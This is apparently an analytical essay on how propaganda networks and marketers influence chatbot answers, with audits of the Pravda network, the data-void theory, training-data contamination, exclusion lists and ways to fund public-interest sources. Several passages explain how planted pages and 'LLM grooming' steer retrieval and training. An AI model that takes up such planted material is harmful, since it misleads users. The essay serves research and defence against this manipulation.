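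A small company in a crowded market has a harder time getting named. In the software market, ChatGPT's odds of naming a vendor were about 40 times as high when it cited an independent page that named the vendor. For the large internet providers, the odds were only about four times as high, because the model could already name them without a source. In 46% of the cases where ChatGPT named an internet provider that wasn't in the question, no cited page mentioned that provider. Some of the difference between the two markets may reflect which vendors are better, but it suggests that a little-known firm should spend on outside coverage before it spends on improving its website, while a famous firm has less need of either.

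Governments and rich campaigns can use their money to cover more questions. Matching determined which questions a page was cited for but had little effect on how often it was cited, so an organisation with hundreds of pages, each answering a different question, has more chances to be cited than one with six. The Hanover Institute's question-style titles fit this finding, while its llms.txt file is of no use on Google. Google treats pages as spam if they are made for every variation of a query mainly to manipulate its results, but how well it detects them is unclear. Nobody has tested whether doubling the number of pages doubles a site's citations.

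### The experiment that would settle it

Martinez reviewed 45 studies and found no technique whose effect on whether an engine finds a page was stable over time and across engines. In a convincing test, researchers would change randomly chosen live pages and let the engines find them unaided.

Researchers could recruit eight competing pages for each of 500 questions, 4,000 pages in all. They would randomly assign each question to one of the five levels of adoption that Martinez proposes, changing none, two, four, six or all eight of its pages, and choose which pages to change at random. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) proposes suitable changes: clearer headings, added evidence, wording closer to the question, or all three together. The test would have to run for more than ten weeks because of the drift, repeat the questions many times a day, and record searches, retrieval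 and citations separately.

If changed pages gained citations when two of the eight had changed but not when all eight had, the contest model would be right, and most GEO spending would cancel out. If they gained none however many had changed, the sceptics would be right about pages. If they gained citations even when all eight had changed, they would probably be taking them from pages outside the experiment, and owners who couldn't pay for changes would be losing citations.

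Such a test would still not measure the effect of what richer actors buy beyond their own pages. Researchers could test this by paying for outside coverage of a random half of the pages, which agencies sell for $500 to $3,000 an article. Covering 2,000 pages would cost at least $1 million, which is probably why nobody has done it.

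## Does planted material reach the answers?

A government that runs its own websites doesn't have to pay for outside coverage. It can set up a hundred sites that look independent and have them publish the same stories all day for crawlers to collect. Researchers disagree about how much this kind of planted material, which is published mainly so that AI systems will learn or retrieve it, affects the answers. Some think volume alone sways them, because a claim on thousands of pages is likely to turn up in both searches and training data. That would give the most influence to whoever can publish the most. Others think planted pages matter only in data voids, where reliable sources are missing, so one page in the right place may do as much as a million.

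### The Pravda network

Most of the research concerns the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites. It began in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and by 2025 it targeted 49 countries. The network writes little of its own. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, it republishes material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers on sites that seem unconnected.

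The usual figure for its output is more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, or about 9,900 a day. That figure comes from the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, as Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported. Pulse-Z, a website citing the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group, gives about 6,000 a day for 2024 and a later peak of 23,000.

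The American Sunlight Project calls the practice "LLM grooming", after the large language models behind chatbots. The best-known statement of intent comes from John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) quotes him telling Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI". Dougan had reason to promise a lot to officials who might support his work, so the quotation is better evidence of his ambition than of its effect.

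### What the audits asked and counted

Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread, wording the question about each story in an innocent, a leading and a malign way. The chatbots repeated the story in 33.55% of the answers, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no real reply in 18.22%, according to infoDOCKET's *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

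The 33% does not measure the network's own influence. Riddle, a website about Russian politics, reports that 56 of the 450 answers linked to a Pravda site. The chatbots repeated a false story in about 151 answers, so at least about 95 of those had no such link. Because the network copies what others publish, the chatbots may have found the same stories on Russian state media or elsewhere.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got much lower figures. On one day in April 2025, they gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok 13 prompts about Kremlin claims, repeating each prompt four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site, but only four used a Pravda link to support the claim. They object that Sadeghi and Blachez published neither their full prompts nor their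 coding rules, used obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and counted some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. Five of the 13 prompts came from the NewsGuard audit, so different questions can't explain the whole gap.

The largest audit also found low rates. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) used automatically written questions, some based on Kremlin propaganda and others on ordinary news about Ukraine. It put 6,000 questions to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Even when the question was about a narrative the Kremlin was pushing, fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with it, and the rate was lower on ordinary questions about Ukraine. More than half of the answers that gave the Kremlin's view also cast doubt on it.

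Audits that count links give higher figures. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, reports that 57% of answers cited at least one state-aligned outlet. FDD asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on the wars in Gaza and Ukraine and the tension between China and Taiwan, ending each with "Cite your sources." It counted any link to an outlet that follows a government's line, whatever the linked article was about. The models cited Al Jazeera, which Qatar's government mostly funds, more than any other state-aligned outlet, and by FDD's count sent users there 52% of the time. A link to Al Jazeera in an answer about Gaza is poor evidence of planted material. FDD did not count how often the answers repeated a false claim, but found that they were often more balanced than the articles they linked to.

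*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an ISD study from about the same time, counted only citations of Russian state media and sites tied to the Russian state. The study put 15 questions about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots in five languages. Such sources appeared in 18% of the 300 answers. The share was 11% for neutral questions and 24% for questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian opinion. Only two links led to the Pravda network.

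The highest figure comes from the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). The Index, a British non-profit company, chose claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and the mainstream press hardly covers, then asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about them. Each model gave 128 answers on contested or false claims, and Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%.

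| Audit | Questions | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 false stories from the Pravda network, three wordings each | The answer repeats the story | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 13 prompts about Kremlin claims, some broad and some narrow | The answer supports the claim | 5% |
| | | The answer links to a Pravda site | 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 15 questions on Ukraine, from neutral to malicious | The answer cites a Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
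| FDD, March 2026 | About 180 questions on three conflicts, each asking for sources | The answer cites any state-aligned outlet | 57% |
| Global Disinformation Index, October 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | The answer repeats the claim, even with a warning | 70–71% |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000 questions from propaganda and from news | The answer agrees with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

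Part of the gap between 5% and 70% arises because the studies counted answers differently. The Index counted an answer that attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and warned that nobody had confirmed it, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that endorsed the claim. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of its answers that repeated one, and Mistral did so in 48%. That is about 20% of all Claude's answers and 34% of Mistral's, which is much closer to the other audits. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the questions, because the Index asked only about subjects where the models were expected to do badly.

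None of these figures is the rate that a typical user meets. Nearly all the questions start from claims that propagandists push, and few people ask whether Russia has captured one particular village. A typical user's rate depends on how many such questions people ask:

rate = (share of questions in a void × rate in voids) + (share outside × rate outside)

Suppose the chatbots repeat planted claims in 70% of answers to questions that fall in a void and in 1% of the rest. If 1% of people's questions about the war fall in a void, the overall rate is 1.7%. If 10% do, it is 7.9%. The Index's audit measures the rate for questions in a void, and Greene and Shapiro's ordinary questions come closest to measuring the rate for the rest, but nobody has measured the share of questions that fall in a void. Greene and Shapiro used software to write their ordinary questions from news stories, and readers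 may ask different ones.

### Chatbots compared with search results

A chatbot's failure rate means little unless we know how search engines would have done on the same questions. NPR, the American public broadcaster, worked with NewsGuard to make that comparison in July 2026. They took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, wrote a neutral and a leading question about each, and gave the questions to six chatbots and four search engines. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the story about three-quarters of the time.

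NPR counted a chatbot's answer as a complete failure if it never challenged the false story, and a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated it. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines. But the AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the links did. Bing's summaries missed the falsehood most of the time, while Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the stories. More people see these summaries than seek out news from a chatbot, so their failures probably matter more. Google told NPR that the questions were "rare" and did not represent normal use, a fair objection to almost every audit in the table.

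FDD's researchers report a handful of contrary examples. When they asked for the latest casualty figures in Ukraine, as an ordinary reader might well do, Claude cited Pravda, while none of the first hundred Google results for the same question linked to it. But FDD chose which cases to report, whereas NPR compared all thirty of its questions and found that chatbots and search engines linked to state media at similar rates.

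### Questions that nobody reliable has answered

Alyukov and colleagues tested chatbots with both broad and narrow questions, and almost all of the 34 links to Pravda appeared in answers to the narrow ones. This suggests that flooding the web does not work in general. No chatbot linked to the network when asked whether American laboratories were developing biological weapons in Ukraine, an old claim that many outlets have debunked. When asked the same question about Armenia, Copilot linked to the network in all eight of its answers.

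NewsGuard's own staff have moved towards this explanation. Three months after the 33% audit, Sadeghi (2025) wrote in *AI and Data Voids* that chatbots do well on events the press covers heavily and fail where coverage is thin. The two sides still disagree about how often chatbots fail, but they now largely agree on where the failures occur. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones, according to NPR.

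An invented event creates a data void, because reliable outlets rarely report that something did not happen. The Global Disinformation Index asked AI chatbots whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Kremlin-aligned sites reported the capture, and the mainstream press did not cover it. Claude reported the Russian claim, named its sources and said it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral gave a different answer each of the eight times it was asked. In one answer it found no evidence of the capture, in some it reported the claim with or without a warning, and in others it stated the capture as fact.

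In March 2026, fake videos showed two foreign rock stars criticising Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. Fact-checkers at the news site CivilNet exposed the videos. Months later, Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan asked four chatbots in three languages whether internationally known artists had criticised him. *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia* reports that 11 of the 24 answers were a confident yes. The videos may not have caused all 11. Claude's leading example was Serj Tankian, the singer of System of a Down, who was not in the videos, and CivilNet found no such criticism from him. A model that has learned to associate famous musicians with criticism of politicians could make that mistake without any planted page.

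Controlled tests also support the void theory. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) found that a single planted page appeared in 31% of answers on subjects with little reliable coverage.

What an engine reads also changes its answers on subjects with plenty of sources. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) asked four models which country disputed territories such as Crimea belong to, and gave them different material to read first. When the models read Wikipedia, their English answers agreed more often with Wikipedia's account of who controls the territory in seven of eight settings, though this is partly circular because Wikipedia was also the answer key. When they read state media, agreement fell in eight of 16 settings and rose in only two. The shift towards a country's own claims was strongest when the models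 read its English-language outlets, which are aimed at foreigners. The models date from 2024. The researchers also chose what the models read, so the test shows how state media can affect answers once retrieved, but not how often an engine retrieves it.

One objection to the void theory is that a propagandist could target voids deliberately, in which case Pravda's links would be a sign of skill. Alyukov and colleagues think this unlikely, because a network targeting voids would be more selective, whereas Pravda translates whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish, including stories that the Western press has covered thoroughly. A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that audits of live chatbots mostly test retrieval, while grooming is supposed to work through training as well. The models that Alyukov and colleagues tested in April 2025 were trained on text collected earlier, when training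 archives held very little from Pravda.

### Pravda in the training data

Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive, releases copies of roughly two billion pages each month, and many developers build their training data from it. The Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, searched the archive for propaganda sites and published the results in April 2026. *Pravda in the pipeline* reports that the archive held 37 articles from Pravda's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Pravda's sites are easy to crawl because they give crawlers a full directory of their pages, while many newspapers block them.

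Even 40,000 pages is about 0.002% of a single monthly release. A model also may not learn from every page in the archive, because developers first remove duplicates and low-quality text. The researchers tested whether Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, had learned from planted articles by giving it the opening of an article and checking whether it could continue in the same words. Its training data ended in December 2023, before Pravda had published most of its articles, so they used articles from older campaigns.

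The results varied widely. Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, had nearly 10,000 pages in the archive from 2023, but the model reproduced none of the text that the researchers tried. A January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about American laboratories in Ukraine had entered the archive at least 17 times, and the model completed it almost word for word. Many sites in Glassbridge, a network run by Chinese public relations firms, left only blank pages in the archive because the crawler couldn't load their text, but the model could still reproduce a press release from Chinese state television that the network had circulated.

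DFRLab's results support a weaker claim than its conclusion that propaganda has already compromised training data and that Pravda's pages will almost certainly skew future answers. The Doppelgänger test shows that thousands of pages can enter the archive without leaving a detectable trace. However, experiments by Waight and colleagues on Chinese state media suggest that a model can absorb a slant without memorising the wording. DFRLab also cites experiments showing that a small amount of malicious text in training data can corrupt even a large model. It is still unknown how much of Pravda's output the newest models have learned.

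Li and colleagues measured state media as a whole in FineWeb, a cleaned version of Common Crawl, separating outlets whose editors a government controls, such as Russia's RT, from independent public ones, such as the BBC. In English, the controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Over the same period, all state media fell from 0.36% of English pages to 0.19%. Multiplying these figures shows that controlled outlets rose from about 0.14% of English pages to 0.18%, while independent ones fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%. Most of the recent change came from independent broadcasters blocking crawlers.

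The shares are far higher in languages with little text online. State media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, 8.3% of the Turkmen and 7.8% of the Belarusian. Most of the Uyghur and Belarusian state media pages came from controlled outlets. For these languages the two theories are nearly the same, because a government with a few busy websites can supply a large part of the available text.

Developers seem to have a good deal of control over whether propaganda on the web reaches a model's answers, through the data they filter out or the way they train the model to treat doubtful claims. The Institute of the Estonian Language asked 60 models 75 questions about 14 propaganda narratives, which they had to answer from memory. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports that Anthropic's Claude models came top and that Mistral's, including its newest, landed in the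 bottom third. The Global Disinformation Index found a gap in the same direction with web search on. If the amount of propaganda on the web decided what models learn, models trained on similar web data should resist it about equally well.

### Exclusion lists

One remedy is to give an engine a list of sites it must not retrieve. The Global Disinformation Index tested this on Claude with 191 sites it had linked to hostile states, comparing 34 answers given without the list to 34 matched answers given with it. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of the answers without the list and one with it. But the answers agreed with the Kremlin's claim about as often either way, in 10 of 34 cases in one condition and 13 in the other.

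The test was too small to prove that the list has no effect. With 34 answers on each side, only a change of more than about 20 percentage points would have stood out from chance. Still, the result fits the void theory. Removing the planted pages doesn't provide a reliable page to replace them, and the engine may find the same claim on a site that the list missed. Maristany de las Casas saw this happen when ChatGPT cited azerbaycan.com, which had reposted an RT article about supposed Ukrainian war crimes. Scripted Chinese news spreads beyond official sites in the same way.

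*Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection*, by NewsGuard, which sells such filters, is more optimistic. It reports that leading chatbots repeated false stories 20% of the time, while a model using NewsGuard's data products repeated none. The protected model often debunked the claims, so it probably had information beyond a list of banned web addresses. It is hard to tell how much the filters contributed, because NewsGuard compared its model with other companies' chatbots and not with the same model without the filters.

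Developers can also filter material before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed Russian-language pages on subjects where Russian law suppresses dissenting views, and who believe they were the first to filter state propaganda in this way. One reason they give is the disputed NewsGuard figure of about a third, so that figure has already affected how at least one company builds its model. They don't report a comparison showing how much the filtering changed the answers.

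Someone also has to decide which outlets go on the list. Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots still give users access to RT and Sputnik, which the European Union has banned since 2022, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). Those two are easy cases, but FDD wants AI companies to demote every state-aligned outlet, including Al Jazeera, which has extensive coverage of Gaza. The database that Li and colleagues used puts Al Jazeera in the same category as China's Xinhua and, since 2025, the American government's Voice of America, so a rule based on state control alone would demote all three.

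Labels would avoid some of these disputes. A reader who sees that a claim about Volnoye comes only from Russia's defence ministry can judge it without a ban on the source. Researchers at the British think tank Demos tested how often models supply this context, using 50 lurid claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group that the EU and the United States have sanctioned. Nilsson-Julien reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that 52% of answers rejected the claims, 16.6% treated them as legitimate or endorsed them, and 30.9% discussed the subject without revealing that the source was under sanctions. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a retired model that was never the public version of ChatGPT.

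### What it costs to fill a void

Pravda's 3.6 million articles a year seem to have little effect on AI answers about subjects that the world's press covers every day. When no reliable source has covered a subject, one page can be enough, as Germain's hot-dog ranking and Burke's deodorant brand showed for a few dollars or less. Volume may still help a propagandist, as it helps a rich campaign, by covering more questions. A network that publishes thousands of articles a day will sometimes have the only page on a question that people start asking.

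Suppose a page costs $500 to produce, 200 people a year ask the question it answers, and it appears in 31% of the replies. It reaches 62 people at about $8 each. If software writes the page for $1, the cost per person falls below two cents. The cheapest click on a ChatGPT advertisement costs about $3. So influence is cheapest where no reliable source has covered the topic, but it reaches few people there unless a rumour spreads and thousands ask a chatbot whether it is true.

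The same arithmetic helps honest publishers. The hydrologist's page on her river may be the only thing that stops an engine from repeating a developer's claim that the river never floods. That page can be worth more to her readers than the hundredth article on a war, but no market pays for it, which is the usual argument for public funding. Wack and other researchers found that fact-checks greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data, but fact-checkers can't refute an invented event until someone has invented it. On heavily covered subjects, a planted page has to compete with thousands of others, which is a reason to doubt that the Hanover Institute's reports change many answers to broad questions about Gaza.

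### Auditing the questions people really ask

Alyukov and colleagues want AI companies to release aggregated data on how people use chatbots, because almost all the research relies on questions researchers made up. With a random sample of real questions, auditors could measure how many fall in a data void and how the engines answer those. Published audits disagree largely because each counted something different, so auditors would need to record separately whether an answer repeats a false claim, adds a warning or links to a planted site.

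If planted claims appear in one answer in a thousand, auditors would need about 96,000 answers to estimate that rate to within a fifth. Greene and Shapiro's system has already collected nearly that many, so a sample of that size is practical. The auditors would also need to ask questions in many languages. In a separate audit of questions about voting in the 2026 American election, Greene and Shapiro's team found that every major commercial model did much worse in Spanish than in English. Judging by the Belarusian and Uyghur figures, models could do even worse in smaller languages.

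To test whether the volume of planted material matters or only the lack of reliable coverage, the auditors could run each question twice, with and without the planted sites, as the Global Disinformation Index did with its 34 pairs. If removing the sites changed answers even where reliable coverage was plentiful, volume would matter in its own right. If it changed them only where coverage was thin, the void theory would be correct for retrieval. To test the training route, a developer would need to train two copies of a model, one with the network's pages and one without. Few outsiders could afford that at commercial scale, and only the companies have records of users' questions.

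## Proposals to pay for public-interest sources

An audit of real questions would show where reliable pages are missing, but someone would still have to pay people to write them. Reformers want governments and donors to fund free sources, AI companies to pay for the material they use, or engines to show readers more about where an answer came from. Much of this depends on engines using a good free page if one exists, an assumption researchers have barely tested.

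### Do engines favour free public sources?

Free access evidently helps entertainment and self-promotion at least as much as it helps public knowledge. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu and colleagues' audit of 55,393 trending searches, found that Wikipedia, which is free to read and reuse and has nothing to sell, received 4.4% of citations, second to YouTube's 5.5%. Facebook and Instagram followed with about 3.7% each.

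Answer engines cite public sources more often on subjects where public bodies publish a lot. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four engines. Wikipedia received 3.6% of the citations, and PubMed Central, the US government's free archive of medical papers, received 3.3%. The 25 most cited sites included many run by official bodies.

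*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures from 11,000 searches. An OpenAI model with web search cited Wikipedia for 49% of them and Google's AI Overviews cited it for 28%, while Google's ordinary results included it for 81%. These figures are probably far higher than typical searches would give, because the questions came from a Google collection that kept only searches with a Wikipedia page among the top five results.

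Huang and colleagues also estimated how much of each cited page's content reached the answer. Wikipedia articles scored 2.6 percentage points above the average source with the OpenAI model and 5.4 points above it in AI Overviews. Government pages scored 4.2 and 3.5 points below average, respectively. The method favours long pages, which may account for some of Wikipedia's advantage. If the result for government pages is real, a statistics office can be cited and still contribute little to the answer.

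For research papers, the usual evidence is a comparison of open and paywalled work. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* found that 77% to 92% of the real papers that ten models cited were free to read, against 50% to 55% of all papers. But the models also tended to cite famous papers, which are more likely to be free, and one of the four subjects was AI research, where authors routinely post their work online. The comparison can't separate the effect of open access from the effects of fame and field.

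A test that changed only the tools' access gives better evidence. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) tested how many of a known set of 102 articles two AI agents could find with and without a university library login. The articles all mention the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. OpenAI's Codex found 42 of them without the login and 82 with it, and Anthropic's Claude Code found 15 and 79. People who ask an ordinary answer engine about storms don't normally have a library login, which puts much of this research out of their reach.

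The same test showed that articles people can read for free can still be closed to machines. Articles in the American Meteorological Society's journals become free after a year. The society's website allowed Codex access but blocked Claude Code. Codex found 8 of the society's 11 articles in the set, while Claude Code found none until it had the login. Wiley offers older articles from the journal *Weather* only as scanned images, so a search can't match a phrase inside them.

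Paywalled findings can also reach engines indirectly, when a researcher with a subscription repeats them in an open paper. *The machine use of human beings* (2026) calls this "human mining" and found that most cited subscription articles have been cited by at least one open paper. The typical wait for the first open citation fell from thirteen years for articles published in 1990 to one year for those published in 2020. An engine may therefore have the finding within a year or so but credit the researcher who repeated it. For recent research, making the original article open might change who gets cited more than it changes the answer.

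The direct evidence that publishing openly leads to more citations in AI answers is weak. A journal could test this by making a random half of its paywalled articles free and counting how often engines cite each half over the next year. The evidence does support the narrower claim that engines often miss material they can't open or search. Letting crawlers in and converting scans to text would cost much less than commissioning new work.

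### Paying for free sources

Wikipedia's budget gives some idea of what a large free source costs. The Wikimedia Foundation, the American charity that runs it, spends about $208 million a year, including $114 million on salaries, according to The Signpost (2026), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers. About 277,000 volunteers contribute without pay, so the budget is about $750 for each of them. A government could not buy that much skilled work for anything close to that price. A larger budget would not necessarily produce more articles, and the Signpost's writer complains that the Foundation's salaries are far higher than anything available to community projects.

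Most of the Wikimedia Foundation's money comes from small donations, which it requests mainly from visitors to Wikipedia. The Associated Press reported that human traffic had fallen 8%, and the Wikimedia Foundation (2026) wrote in its draft plan for 2026–27 that visits from Google were falling while bot traffic was growing faster than ever. The Foundation therefore has fewer visitors to ask for donations, while it has to serve more bot traffic.

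The Foundation already charges some of the companies that run those machines. Anyone may copy Wikipedia for free, but large users can pay for Wikimedia Enterprise, which delivers the same text faster and in bulk. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Enterprise financial report, fiscal year 2024–2025* shows that the service brought in $8.3 million from 13 paying customers, up from $3.4 million the year before. The $8.3 million was 4% of the Foundation's revenue. Oltrepier, Bri and Kolbe (2025), in *Election cycles come and go, and Wikimedia Foundation achieves record revenue*, reported that the service had its first full year of profit and had repaid its startup costs. In January 2026 the Foundation announced Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners. It did not disclose the terms, according to *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral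 AI, and Perplexity*.

Wikipedia is the most convincing working example of AI companies paying for a public source, because its text stays free for everyone else. The arrangement works because the companies need a huge, constantly changing collection. They have no such reason to pay for the hydrologist's six pages, which a crawler can copy in a second.

Open Future's *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (2026) proposes a larger effort, a "Wikimedia and AI mission" in which several funders would invest together and share a claim on the results. The mission would include rules for how AI companies use shared knowledge and a programme to develop AI around Wikimedia's projects. The white paper presents the 2027 AI summit in Geneva as an opportunity to advance the mission, which is still a proposal.

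Official statistics are probably the cheapest sources to start with, since governments have already paid to collect them. Agencies would still have to publish each table in a form that software can read and state the main figures in a sentence or two. Chen and Koudas found that pages with a paragraph closely matching the question got more citations, so a river agency could write "the river reached 4.2 metres in June 2013" above the table. Britain is developing a National Data Library to join up government datasets, mainly for researchers and public services. The library will do little for people who ask chatbots questions unless it also produces pages that answer engines can find.

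Research funders can require open publication. Since July 2025, the US National Institutes of Health has required researchers it funds to make accepted papers free in PubMed Central as soon as a journal publishes them. Collections such as Common Corpus gather text that is out of copyright or openly licensed, so any developer can train models on it without negotiating a deal. But out-of-copyright books are old, and correcting a current falsehood through training is slow.

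Public broadcasters cost far more than Wikimedia. The BBC receives about £3.8 billion a year from the licence fee, yet it has tried to block AI companies' crawlers. A government could make access for crawlers a condition of funding. The broadcaster would then lose some visits and most of its bargaining power with AI companies, and commercial newspapers could fairly object that public money was supplying their competitors for free. But letting broadcasters block crawlers makes it easier for state-controlled outlets to influence AI answers. In Li and colleagues' data, independent public media almost vanished from the English training text while the presence of controlled outlets kept growing.

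The most targeted idea is to commission reporting on questions that have no reliable answer. Auditors would identify these questions in a sample of real ones, a fund would pay a reporter or researcher to answer each, and the published answers would stay free and open to crawlers. The closest existing schemes are grants to fact-checkers. Allaham and Diakopoulos found that about 16% of the pages answer engines cited were AI-generated, according to a detection tool, and that the share was highest for environmental questions. AI-generated pages can be accurate, but this suggests that they are already filling gaps that nobody has paid a person to fill.

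Suppose the fund spends $10 million a year on 10,000 pages, at $1,000 each for writing, checking and updating. If 200 people ask about each page's subject and the page appears in 31% of the answers, the fund reaches 620,000 people at about $16 each. That is several times the price of a click on a ChatGPT advertisement. The fund would therefore have to choose questions where a wrong answer does real harm, such as flood risk or drug safety, or where a rumour could suddenly lead thousands of people to ask.

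### Making AI companies pay

Existing licences go mostly to large publishers, so reformers have looked for ways to strengthen smaller ones. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that producers should bargain together. They reason that competition pushes a product's price towards the cost of one more unit, and another copy of a news story costs almost nothing. Producers have survived because copyright, secrecy or the effort of digesting information slowed others down. AI removes much of that effort, which widens the gap between what information is worth to society and what its producers earn.

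Vincent and colleagues want journalists, researchers and other producers to form joint ventures that pool rights to their work, appoint trusted representatives to negotiate with AI companies, and close off ways for the companies to train on the material without a deal. Competition law is an obstacle because a group of publishers that fixes a price may look like a cartel. Vincent and colleagues therefore ask regulators for a "safe harbour", a rule stating that such ventures are legal. They concede in a footnote that large enough coalitions could behave like cartels.

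Danish news publishers already negotiate with technology companies through a joint organisation. In Australia, platforms designated by the government must bargain in good faith with news publishers. Stiglitz, in Ethosfera's *Joseph Stiglitz on AI and the economics of truth*, praises the Australian approach because the weaker side can appeal to the competition authority. The scheme dates from 2021, before answer engines, and depends on platforms wanting the news. Meta, Facebook's owner, announced in 2024 that it would not renew its Australian deals.

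Vincent and colleagues also argue against simply subsidising free information, because everyone can use it but those with the most money can do the most with it, so openness may increase the power of the largest AI companies. This is plausible as a claim about who profits, but it matters less to someone who asks a chatbot about floods and needs an answer based on the right page.

A serious weakness of bargaining is that persuaders don't join the coalition. In the earlier example, visits paid for 80 articles on a subject and interested parties paid for 20. If talks fail and the producers of the 80 withdraw them, the engine can read only the articles from interested parties. The coalition has to hold out until users notice that the answers are worse, and many would not. Vincent and colleagues make the proposal in a position paper and do not test how engines or users would respond.

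A levy on a company's revenue avoids part of the problem with fees per use, which give an AI engine a reason to favour free promotional material. *AI and the Future of Humanity's Knowledge* (Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet, 2026) proposes that AI systems pay producers for the content they use, and also that taxes on digital companies support high-quality media through independent institutions. Suppose an engine can answer a question about a dietary supplement from a patients' charity for one cent, or from the manufacturer's page for free. With a fee per use, the company saves money if the engine uses the manufacturer's page. With a levy on its revenue, the company pays the same either way.

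Britain already taxes 2% of the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users, and the money goes into the general budget. At that rate, a tax on ChatGPT's worldwide advertising revenue, then running at $1 billion a year, would raise about $20 million a year. No single country could tax the whole amount, but a levy that also covered subscriptions would raise more. In December 2024 Australia proposed a charge on large platforms that they could reduce by making deals with publishers. Governments that impose such taxes risk trade retaliation from the United States, where most of the companies are based.

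### A designed market and the penalty on originality

Stronger copyright may not remove the need for levies. A clear right to refuse could help producers demand a fair price, but Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Market Design for AI* that creators would still be underpaid because a dominant AI company can hold prices down. They also argue that the most original creators would cut back the most.

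A simplified example shows why. Suppose a company gains $1,000 from each article by a writer whose work is unlike anyone else's. Writing n articles costs her $50 × n² in total, so each one costs more than the last. Society does best if she writes ten, the point at which another article would cost as much as it is worth. But the company sets a single price for all her articles, so to get a sixth it would have to pay more for the first five as well. It earns most by offering $500 each, and she writes five.

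| | Best for society | Company sets the price | Regulated intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles written | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Value to the company | $10,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Payment to the writer | – | $2,500 | $7,500 |
| Her cost | $5,000 | $1,250 | $5,000 |
| Her gain | – | $1,250 | $2,500 |
| Company's gain | – | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Total gain | $5,000 | $3,750 | $5,000 |

When thousands of writers cover the same story, each extra report adds little, so society needs only a small amount of work from each. If the company reduces that amount much further, it loses information it can't get elsewhere. Dai and colleagues show that, as the number of writers grows, the work each one does approaches about 79% of the socially best amount, against 50% for the original writer. They call the difference the "originality penalty". The company discourages a larger share of the socially best amount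 of work from original writers, though it doesn't necessarily pay them less per article.

In a longer-run version of the model, better AI makes the problem worse. Ordinary writers rely on AI more as it improves, so their work becomes more alike and adds less to the next AI model. The price the company pays for writing falls, original writers leave for better-paid work, and the AI's quality reaches a limit that more of the same kind of text cannot raise. This result depends on the company paying everyone the same price. Dai and colleagues note that if it could recognise and reward original work, original writers would stay.

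Their remedy is a regulated intermediary that bargains for all the creators at once and uses a two-part tariff (a price per unit plus a fixed sum). In the example, it pays the writer the full $1,000 an article, so she writes ten. It deducts a fixed $2,500 from her total and passes that to the company as a discount. The deduction is the same however much she writes, so it doesn't discourage her from writing more. The last column of the table assumes that the two sides bargain as equals and that the intermediary costs nothing to run.

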